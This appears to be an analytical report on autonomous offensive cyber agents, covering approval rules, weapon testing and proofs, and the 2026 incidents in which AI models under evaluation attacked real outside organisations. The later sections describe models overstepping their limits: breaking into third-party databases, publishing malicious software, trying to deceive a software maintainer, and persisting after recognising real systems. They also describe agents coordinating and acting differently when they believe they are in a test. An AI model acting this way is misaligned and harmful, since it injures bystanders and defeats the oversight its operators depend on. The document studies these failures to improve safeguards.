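The Army's main argument for giving agents more freedom is about defence. On 27 April 2026, it brought in 14 technology executives for an exercise set in a 2027 Pacific crisis. In the scenario, an adversary used AI to attack Army networks in waves, adapting to the defences faster than people could respond. Eubank said in Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* that telling someone to "patch faster" in such conditions is "just unrealistic".

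Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, with more risk acceptable in a conflict than in peacetime. Eubank's staff began working on a "continuum" of acceptable risk. The exercise was a discussion rather than a detailed simulation, so it gathered the executives' opinions about autonomy but did not measure how well autonomous agents would perform.

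Speed is a strong reason to let a defensive agent act without approval when it has seconds to block an intrusion. Waiting may let the attacker through, and a mistaken firewall block on the Army's own network is usually easy to remove. An attacker can often choose when to act, and so has more time to ask for approval. For offensive agents, the better argument is that operators cannot reach a disconnected target or supervise hundreds of intrusions at once. But in both cases, the agent has more freedom when its operators know less about what it is doing.

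Even in war, some actions are more urgent than others, so a wartime setting that relaxed every limit would also go further than the need for speed justifies. Commanders could let agents take quick, reversible actions without approval but still require it for actions that might disrupt a hospital or water supply.

### Working out an approval rule

Suppose ten agents each take 600 actions an hour, and the operators have a reliable connection to all of them. The first version of the rule requires a person to approve every action except reading information on machines already in scope.

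| Action | Actions per hour | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading information on a machine in scope | 5,640 | No |
| Entering another machine | 240 | Yes |
| Changing data or ordinary settings | 114 | Yes |
| Stopping a service or affecting physical equipment | 6 | Yes |

Only 6% of the actions need approval, but that makes 360 requests an hour. If a proper review takes three minutes, the operation needs 18 reviewers working without a break. A single reviewer would have ten seconds for each request. If 1 request in 100 is a mistake and a rushed reviewer catches a fifth of the mistakes, about three an hour will go ahead with a person's approval.

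The operators can reduce the number of requests without dropping the most important ones. They might approve entry to named groups of machines, averaging 40 machines each, which turns 240 requests into six. The harness might automatically allow 108 of the 114 changes because it can reverse them, leaving six that need approval. Adding the six most serious actions brings the total to 18 requests an hour.

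One reviewer could just manage 18 requests an hour, at an average of three minutes each, but requests do not arrive at even intervals. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times, the average wait before a review starts is *t* × *u*/(1 − *u*), where *t* is the average review time and *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With *t* at three minutes and *u* at 0.9, the wait is 27 minutes. A second reviewer cuts it to under a minute. Operators who staff only for the average workload will create long delays, and reviewers will feel pressure to hurry.

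The drawback of the shorter list is that a group of 40 machines might include one that belongs to a water utility. Each approval should therefore cover only machines with the same known owner and purpose, and any other machine should need a new request. Changes to physical equipment should stay in the most serious class even when the setting is easy to restore.

Approval becomes a formality when reviewers have too little time to investigate, when their only information is the agent's own description of the proposed action, or when the harness goes ahead if nobody answers. A low refusal rate could mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that the reviewers miss them. Operators can tell which by adding deliberately wrong requests, which the harness will never carry out, and counting refusals. If reviewers approve 15 out of 20 of these requests, the approval rule is giving little protection.

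An agent like ECHOTRIBBLE could not use even the shorter rule for long. It would send 18 requests an hour, or 432 a day, and each would create traffic that might expose the operation. On a disconnected network, it would get no answer. The makers would have to decide on the serious actions before release, and the safest choice would be to leave the agent unable to take them. If it could still take them with tools it found on the target, whoever approved the release would also be accepting that risk.

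## How offensive software is tested and how much the tests prove

Whoever approves a release needs an estimate of how likely each limit is to fail, and most of the evidence comes from testing. A careful test programme starts with reading the code and ends with running the software among many machines, so that testers catch the easily found faults before they run expensive trials. States also need the test results for the legal review of a new weapon.

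### Six stages of testing

In a code review, people who did not write the software read it and look for any path around its limits. They can find faults that a trial would rarely trigger, such as the leftover code in Stuxnet, which a trial on the target's own equipment would not have set off. Reviewers can also read an AI agent's harness, but this does not show them what choices its model will make.

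Testers next run the software on a single isolated computer, changing one detail of that computer at a time, such as its language, its software version or a file the target check expects to find. The National Academies warn that minute details of configuration can affect the outcome of a cyberattack. Testers cannot try every combination, since 20 settings with two values each make more than a million. But they can learn whether the software crashes, how much load one copy creates and what the software does when it cannot read one of the computer's properties.

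A trial on a replica of the target shows whether the target check recognises the right machine and whether the payload has the intended effect. The National Academies note that a state may be able to buy or steal an example of the system and test it extensively. For a check like Stuxnet's, the replica also has to be running, because the software acts only after detecting particular behaviour from the plant. Even a good replica contains only the target, so this stage gives almost no information about bystanders.

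Testers add bystander systems to the test range, an isolated network that imitates real ones. These might include a hospital's records server, a mail server that two ministries share and a factory with the same control system as the target. Testers then record every machine the software enters, slows down or attacks. The most useful bystander systems closely resemble the target. If the software checks for centrifuges, five simulated plants with similar motors might test that check much better than a thousand ordinary office computers would.

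Testers then try to make the limits fail. They set clocks wrong, block the stop signal, remove a property that the target check reads, or give the imitation hospital an address that the target used to have. With an AI agent, they can also plant false text or leave a forbidden tool where it would make the task easier. They want to find out whether each limit fails safely, for instance by withholding the payload when a check's result is unclear. Outsiders should run this stage, since designers tend to test for the failures they have already thought of.

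In the last stage, the operators rehearse recalling the software. They order it to stop in the middle of a trial, while some machines are switched off or disconnected, and count the copies still running. If 190 of 200 copies halt within ten minutes, six halt when their machines reconnect and four never halt, planners know to expect that some copies will be impossible to recall. A rehearsal can also reveal that the recall depends on something the weapon disrupts, such as a network that it clogs, as the Morris worm did.

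### The reported rehearsal of Stuxnet

No government has confirmed the best-known trial of a cyber weapon on a replica. *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011) reported that Israel had tried Stuxnet on working centrifuges at Dimona, the centre of its undeclared nuclear arms programme. The article's sources said these centrifuges were virtually identical to Iran's at Natanz. They were P-1s, a Dutch design stolen by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who later sold such machines to Iran.

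The United States had acquired P-1 centrifuges from Libya and shipped some to Britain for joint trials, but they were apparently too crude and temperamental to spin properly. Israel reportedly mastered them with great difficulty. If the machines in a replica keep breaking down by themselves, testers cannot easily tell which failures the software caused.

The evidence for the Dimona trial is thin. The statement that Israel used its centrifuges to test Stuxnet comes from an anonymous American expert on nuclear intelligence. Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli bomb programme, told Broad and colleagues that centrifuges had long been important at Dimona, but that he had no specific knowledge about Israel and the worm.

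The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) describes trials in the United States. Officials borrowed some of the Libyan centrifuges for what they called "destructive testing" and divided the work among several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear workers would not guess the purpose. The worm lay hidden for days or weeks, then changed the machines' speed so suddenly that they broke. After these small trials, the officials declared the worm ready to test on Natanz. Both accounts could be true, since the two countries reportedly developed the worm together.

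The same article reports that Stuxnet escaped in 2010 because of a programming error. The worm spread to an engineer's computer at Natanz and did not detect the change in its surroundings when the engineer later connected that computer to the internet. Officials told President Obama that they thought the Israelis had modified the code. Langner thinks the worm spread as its makers intended. If the officials were right, someone changed the weapon and no later test caught the mistake. If Langner is right, the danger came from contractors' laptops, which a trial on centrifuges would not have included. In either case, the reported trials showed whether the worm could break the machines, but not where else it would spread.

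### What the Pentagon's testers have published

Congress created the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to report on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its annual reports are among the few public sources on how the United States tests offensive cyber tools.

The *Cybersecurity* chapter of DOT&E's 2016 report describes regional military commands that wanted to use offensive cyber tools but had little confidence in them, because the developers had not tested them realistically. Some developers waived tests to save time and money. But approvals were slow partly because nobody had measured the tools' effects and risks, so skipping tests may have saved less time than the developers hoped.

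That year the office sponsored several trials at the commands' request, in which the tools faced a thinking adversary throughout. The results "differed greatly" from those of the limited laboratory tests. DOT&E says the trials were fast and cheap, improved performance and reduced unwanted knock-on effects. It gives no figures, and a test office has an interest in recommending more tests. Still, the reported reduction in knock-on effects is rare public evidence that realistic trials can protect bystanders.

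The limited realism of offensive tests remained a problem. The office sent out a memorandum about it in January 2017, according to the next year's edition of DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*. It was also working out what data planners would need for tools that predict a cyber weapon's effects. The 2020 edition calls realistic testing of offensive tools "not as routine or rigorous" as commanders need. The office observed or assessed seven offensive events that year, with tools ranging from tactical devices for use against terrorists to advanced attacks on states. Testers lacked experts, intelligence about the targets and their defences, and ranges for attacks that travel by radio. They also expected AI to require entirely new methods of assessment, which DOT&E was developing with other government bodies by 2023.

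US Cyber Command plans, rehearses and conducts operations with a set of systems called the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture. The most recent account, DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, reports that nobody carried out operational tests of the whole architecture in the 2025 fiscal year. Teams tested some components, but mostly for their resistance to attack rather than for the effects of the weapons those components launch. Developers update the software too often for testers to keep up. As a result, the armed services "continue to field multiple capabilities with insufficient testing".

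The office has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office then removed 90 of the 173 weapons on its oversight list. That number overstates the loss of oversight because some of those programmes had ended or merged with others, but the office decided that it no longer needed to watch the rest. Both articles draw on a review by Congress's auditors, which covers weapons of all kinds.

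### HACCS and the attempt to build a safe agent

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, once tried to build assurance into an autonomous cyber tool from the start. DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017) invited proposals for software agents that would enter other people's networks and neutralise botnets, which are groups of machines that an attacker secretly controls. The machines' owners would not need to take part or even know. The Welchia worm had taken a similar approach in 2003. Angelos Keromytis, who managed the HACCS programme, listed Welchia in *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017) among earlier efforts that were feasible in principle but unreliable and unsafe.

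DARPA wanted limits on where an agent could move and clear conditions for ending its work. An agent that found no botnet had to stop cleanly. The method of entry could not disturb a machine, even if the planners had misidentified it. Keromytis told potential contractors to minimise side effects and measure any they could not avoid. The rules of operation would cover whether and how an agent could act on critical infrastructure.

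The targets became stricter over three phases of 16 months each. "Verified" here means that the developers have proved mathematically that the code obeys stated rules.

| Phase | Accuracy in finding botnets and identifying devices | Simulated network layouts | Agent code verified | Rules of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10 | 30% | No target |
| 2 | 90% | 1,000 | 75% | Written in formal language |
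| 3 | 95% | 10,000 | 95% | Verified |

These safety targets were unusually concrete, but meeting them would still have left considerable risk. Suppose that 1% of a million networks contain a botnet, and that the detector correctly classifies 95% of infected networks and 95% of clean ones. It would correctly flag 9,500 infected networks and wrongly flag 49,500 clean ones, so about five out of six networks the agents entered would have nothing to repair. The rule about stopping cleanly would then matter more than the ability to remove a botnet.

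The target for simulated layouts also measured success more than safety. Developers had to show that an agent could move through a layout and have an effect, but it might do both while disrupting other machines. Which code lacks a proof matters more than how much, because the unproven 5% could include an important limit.

DARPA planned to have the developers evaluate their own work and then check it independently with the Air Force Research Laboratory. In July 2020 an official said the programme was making progress in bringing AI into cyber operations (Janes, 2020). The programme has since ended, but its official page, DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*, gives no results. HACCS is therefore a good example of what a safety requirement might look like, but it isn't evidence that anyone can meet one.

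### What a mathematical proof can settle

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule. A trial covers one sequence of events, but a proof can cover every sequence possible under the described conditions, including those nobody would think to try.

Suppose an agent's harness may carry out at most three changes without human approval. It keeps a count of the changes remaining, which starts at three. When the agent requests a change, the harness rejects the request if the count is zero. Otherwise, it subtracts one from the count and carries out the change. The changes made plus the changes remaining always equal three, because they equal three at the start and each permitted change adds one to the first number and subtracts one from the second. The count never goes below zero, so the harness can never make more than three changes, whatever the agent requests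 and however long it runs.

No checker can correctly report, for every program, whether that program will ever wipe a disk. Suppose one existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. If the result is "will wipe", the program stops without touching the disk, and if it is "will not wipe", the program wipes the disk. The checker is wrong in both cases. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936, and Henry Rice extended it in 1953 to every question about what programs compute, except trivial ones that have the same answer for all programs.

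The argument assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, so in principle a checker could go through every state of a real machine. But one kilobyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8,192 possible states, a number with almost 2,500 digits.

Turing's result rules out a method that works for every program, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program obeys a rule, as the harness example shows. Developers can make a proof easier by keeping the program small, limiting how many times each loop can repeat and forbidding the program to rewrite itself. A checking tool can also return "unknown", which a cautious reviewer can treat as a failure. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, an operating-system core, meet their specification. DARPA was interested in "correct-by-construction" methods, in which developers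 build the program and its proof together.

Every proof depends on assumptions about what lies outside the program. A proof that a weapon stops on its expiry date assumes that the clock is right, and a proof that it attacks only listed addresses assumes that those addresses still belong to the target. The proof for the harness in the example assumes that the harness handles one request at a time and that nothing else on the machine alters its count. An adversary who controls the machine can alter the count. No proof about the weapon's code can show who depends on a server or what will happen to a hospital when that server fails.

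The rule may also be incomplete. If "change" means altering a file, the harness could be proven to follow the rule and still let the agent shut down any number of services, because shutting down a service doesn't alter a file.

Proofs help least with the choices of a learned model. Vignard wrote in 2017 that nobody could verify that a system based on artificial neural networks would perform as requested, because its calculations were too complex to trace. Researchers can prove narrow facts about some networks, for example that a small change to an input will not alter the output. But to prove that an agent will never harm a hospital, they would need precise definitions of "hospital" and "harm" in terms of the model's inputs, and nobody has such definitions.

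This affects how to read a figure such as HACCS's 95%. Keromytis suggested that agents might learn from the behaviour of human operators how to move through networks. The code that runs a learned model can be short and easy to verify, but the model's choices depend on numbers it acquired in training. A developer could therefore verify all of the code without proving anything about where the agent will go. It is more useful to prove that the harness checks every command against a list of permitted actions, because that proof holds even when the model makes a bad choice, as long as the harness stays intact.

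### How many clean trials are enough

Testers have to rely on trials for whatever a proof leaves out. If the trials are independent and a limit fails in a fraction *p* of them, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than that, *n* trials would all pass less than 5% of the time. Testers who see no failures in *n* trials therefore use 3/*n* as the upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

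To show that a limit fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The last column of the table applies each bound to a worm that reaches 100,000 bystander systems, roughly the number of computers Stuxnet infected.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow among 100,000 bystander systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
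| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The bound is the highest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well. The real rate may be much lower, but an official who has only the test results cannot assume that it is.

Thirty thousand trials may be practical for software that acts quickly. If each trial takes an hour and a test range can run ten at once, they would take 125 days. The later version of Stuxnet monitored the motors for about 13 days before it acted, so 30,000 full trials on 100 replicas would take almost 11 years. Testers could shorten this by feeding the software recorded readings at high speed, but it would never run under those conditions in actual use.

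A single failure raises the number of trials needed to reach the same bound to about 47,000. If the developers repair the fault, testers have to start the count again, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. In the 2026 cyber tests in which AI models attacked real systems, there were 6 failures in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a campaign of 1,000 runs has about a 4% chance of producing even one failure. Testers would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

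### Why real trials prove less

The rule of three assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the conditions the weapon will meet. Tests of offensive software rarely come close to satisfying this assumption.

Suppose testers run 1,000 trials on each of 30 network layouts. If failure depends mainly on the layout, they have sampled 30 layouts rather than 30,000 independent cases. If no trial fails, the upper bound on the share of layouts that cause a failure is about 10%, not 0.01%. By the same reasoning, HACCS's increase from 10 simulated layouts to 10,000 was a real gain. If the layouts were a fair sample of real networks and no agent did harm in any of them, the bound would drop from 26% to 0.03%. But when one program generates all the layouts, they share its programmer's assumptions about what networks look like.

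A range also contains only what its builders knew to include. They may leave out an old printer, an undocumented link to another company or a contractor who plugs in a laptop once a month, and any of these could carry the software to a bystander. The National Academies write that planners often cannot reliably predict how the effects of a cyberattack will cascade. An AI agent may also behave differently if the range looks artificial.

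The target also keeps changing. Suppose it runs 20 programs, each with a 5% chance of an update in any week. If the updates are independent, the chance that the target still matches its replica is 36% after one week and less than 2% after four. Many updates will make no difference to the weapon, but the testers cannot know which without obtaining the updates and repeating the trials.

Adversaries cause the most serious problem, because they do not act at random. A fault that appears in one out of a million random inputs would probably go undetected in any practical series of trials. But an adversary who finds that input can use it every time, so the failure rate in tests is a poor guide to the failure rate in use. This may partly explain why the Pentagon's trials against a thinking adversary gave such different results from its laboratory tests. Testers can help by deliberately trying to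 break the limits, but the value of these attempts depends on the testers' skill, which the number of trials without a failure does not measure.

### What imperfect testing is still worth

Testing is still worthwhile because frequent faults show up in few trials. About 30 trials have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs one time in ten, and 300 trials have the same chance of revealing one that occurs one time in a hundred. The Pentagon's 2016 trials led developers to reduce side effects and apparently did not take much time or money.

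Before approving a release, officials should compare the number of clean trials, *n*, with the number of bystander systems the software could reach, *N*. Otherwise they may treat a modest series of clean trials as permission for a very large release. The expected number of failures is at most *N* × 3/*n*. Keeping that limit at or below one takes at least three clean trials for each bystander system, so a worm that might reach 100,000 machines needs 300,000 trials, while software that can reach at most 13 needs 39.

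An expected number of failures just below one is still a poor standard if a failure could shut down a hospital. To bring it below 1 in 100, testers need 100 times as many trials, which means 3,900 for the software with the tight cap and 30 million for the worm. A good range could manage the 3,900. When testers cannot run enough trials, developers can often reduce the expected number further by lowering *N* than by adding trials. This only works if the cap on spread is reliable, so the cap needs the strongest evidence, preferably a proof as well as trials.

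Testing may also encourage commanders to use these weapons. The commands that asked for the Pentagon's trials wanted enough confidence to include the tools in their plans. Better-tested weapons should do less harm in each operation, but if commanders use them more often, the total harm could still rise.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the software, one description of the target and one environment. When any of these changes, testers have to decide which results still hold.

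| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Values in the target check | Trials on the replica and on near matches |
| The program's code | Code review, proofs and any trials the change could affect |
| An agent's model, instructions or tools | All trials of the agent's choices, with the count back at zero |
| The target or its defences | Trials on an updated replica, including attempts to break the limits |
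| Servers or links to the operators | The rehearsal of recall |

A small edit to a weapon's code can invalidate many earlier trials. The officials who briefed President Obama on the suspected change to Stuxnet did not know whether Americans had been involved in it. When two organisations can alter a weapon, each needs to know which version the other has tested. A simple precaution is to record a digital fingerprint of the approved code and refuse to release anything that does not match it.

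Computers can quickly repeat a proof after an edit and run automated trials overnight. Trials that need skilled human opponents are harder to repeat, which is one reason the Pentagon's testers have fallen behind developers who update their software continually. In its report for the 2025 fiscal year, as in the two before it, DOT&E recommended that Cyber Command schedule regular operational tests, starting in 2026.

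Approval to release a weapon should lapse after a fixed period, or earlier if planners learn of a relevant change, because the target may change the day after a test. The right period depends on the target. A factory's control system may stay the same for years, while an office network may change every week.

Operators cannot retest a weapon that keeps learning after they lose contact with it. Vignard points out that such a system changes as it interacts with its environment, so the version that acts may differ from the one the testers approved. Its makers have to switch off the learning before release if they want their test results to keep any value.

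## The 2026 cyber tests in which AI models attacked real systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that models they were testing had acted against real third parties outside the tests. Nobody had built these models as weapons, but the testers had told them to break into computers and had let them work for hours without approval for each step, much as a military agent might.

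### Why laboratories remove safeguards for tests

Before a company releases a model, it needs to know how much the model could help an attacker. Released models usually come with classifiers, separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited hacking. Testers switch the classifiers off to find out what the model itself can do, because a test with them on would mostly measure how well the classifiers work. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its testers also gave models open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it.

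In Anthropic's own tests, its models kept their safety training, which is the first layer of limits on an agent. OpenAI tested models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks.

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The tester invents a scenario, hides secret information (the "flag") on a machine, and asks the model to break in and retrieve it by any method it can find. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or does not, but the score does not show what else the model did along the way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that these exercises favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

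### OpenAI's missed warnings

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had got out of an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a test.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises OpenAI's August technical report. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. The monitoring raised an alarm in time, but it relied on people to recognise how serious the problem was.

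*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that several agents coordinated over multiple days. Two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They had planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had noted gaps (METR, 2026). Independent investigators therefore depend on the company to find and hand over the right records.

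Axios reports that Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and that attorneys general in other states have asked the company to preserve documents.

### Anthropic's first account

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

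All three incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag, so the models had no enforced or instructed limit to keep them away from outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* notes in a correction that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape".

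The overall rate of six runs in 141,006 is very low, but it is a poor guide to the risk in the exercises that went wrong. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise and hit the same company.

### How the three models responded

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It found the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of customer or business data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but none of the runs stopped for that reason.

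Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one that belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and it never seriously reconsidered.

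The third model, built for internal research, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down. It searched elsewhere and broke into a real company's application. It stopped after it recognised that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped, but it warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. It blamed the way the tests had been set up and run more than the models. In its view, the models had behaved much as expected after receiving false information, and the main remedy was to secure the test environment.

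### The fourth incident and a new explanation

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it from quitting. It then attacked a third party's machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

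Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The result is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how reliable the search was. If the search had a 50% chance of detecting each incident, it would still have found all four about one time in 16.

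By September, Anthropic had also revised its explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now attributed their behaviour partly to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified their actions) and partly to recklessness (continuing the task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But cutting them off would have hidden the models' faults without fixing them.

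### What happened when researchers changed the evidence

Much of the new explanation is based on resampling experiments. Researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen point, edit the evidence in it, and have the model continue from there many times. If adding a piece of evidence makes the model attack less often, that evidence probably affects its decision, so researchers do not have to rely on the model's own account of its reasons.

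| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real system in 69% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Firm note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the internet was real | Little change in its actions |
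| Mythos 5 | Unambiguous statement that the system was real | No uploads by the original route |
| Research model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| Research model | Own reasoning edited to say that the company was real | Stopped in 100% |

Opus 4.7 already recognised that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. The issue was whether it had permission to access the system. When researchers asked if it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it did not. It almost never raised the question of what its authorisation covered unprompted.

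Mythos 5's behavior was more troubling. When it was about to commit to its plan, it said the internet was or might be real in about 11% of reruns without added evidence of this, and in about 88% with it. Yet it went ahead about as often either way, in roughly 45% of reruns. An unambiguous statement that the internet was real stopped the original plan, but in 22% of reruns the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

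Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the history of the run. The copies classified 79% of these results as probably coming from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% of them as real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but did so much less accurately during the task.

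Reminding Mythos 5 of the scope worked well only for a short time. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. An instructed limit can therefore weaken quickly even when the instruction is still in the agent's record.

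The research model's decision to stop also looks less encouraging than it did in July. When researchers reran the model from the moment it had recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the chances were not independent, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

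Each rerun in these experiments starts partway through a transcript that may already contain harmful actions, so the model may just be continuing the pattern. The rates in the table therefore apply to operations that have already gone wrong and do not show how often an operation would go wrong.

Anthropic also used tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool detected a signal that the environment was real. This could mean the model had doubts it did not write down. But these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the evidence weak.

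### Repeating the exercise in a simulation

Anthropic built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the stated scope, to see how they behave from the start of a task. It counted severely harmful actions, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so 31% of the time, and Claude Mythos 5.1 33% of the time.

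In this test, the newer models did much better than Mythos 5, which was an outlier, but no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which scored 21% and 22%. The newer models clearly improved in a separate set of coding tasks that tempted models to probe the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Anthropic warns against taking the percentages at face value. An automated auditor ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often a model in real use would face an impossible task with unclear permission. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They may have had good reason to think so if the people the auditor simulated wrote in an obviously artificial way.

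A bad score on this test could come from a model that is harmless whenever it thinks people are real, or from one that too readily decides they are not real. The simulation cannot easily distinguish between the two, so the resampling of the real incidents is valuable despite its own weakness.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test and targeted real people or organisations. All took place between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions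 caused real-world harm, but said that several had come close to doing so.

One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The ten runs AISI counted were therefore not ten independent failures.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. In Anthropic's review, the rate across all models was about 1 in 23,500. The two figures are compatible because the conditions were so different. AISI's challenge was hard, internet access was open, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think no solution existed within the scope. An official who knew only the lower figure would have badly underestimated the risk in AISI's test.

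The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI also had not told them to avoid using the internet in this way or deceiving people. It had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

### Keeping the test from causing harm

In Anthropic's incidents, nobody noticed for months that the test ranges were open to the internet, and the fictional scenarios had made the tests seem safe. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

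By the end of August, Anthropic had introduced several layers of protection and asked outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to adopt similar ones. Testers should cut off internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. The prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope and give boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If the prompt instead says that the model has no internet access, and this turns out to be false, the model has no rule to follow.

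Anthropic's own environments now have a monitor that blocks an attempt to break out before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids the problem OpenAI had in June, when the test continued while people decided what the alarm meant. The monitor will sometimes end a harmless test, but that does much less harm than an attack on an outsider.

This lesson also applies to military agents, and a mistake with one could be worse. If a company's model gets out of a test, its goal is still only to find a flag. An Army agent designed to move between devices, hide its traffic and disable what it found would do those things to whoever it reached. The military can reduce the risk by testing on a range with no physical connection to other networks. But it relies on contractors to build its software, and Anthropic's case shows how two organisations can each misunderstand what the other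 has secured.

A secret military programme would also find it harder to respond after accidentally attacking a company, because it might have to reveal the weapon to contact the victims and publish what had happened, as Anthropic could. Two of Anthropic's victims learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic told them, so a lack of complaints after a military test would be weak evidence that no real systems had been attacked.

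### Agents that think they are in a simulation

If an agent behaves differently when it concludes that nothing is real, a test on an artificial network may overstate or understate the danger. The agent may do things in the test that it would not do to real people, or it may recognise a safety test and behave better than it would in use.

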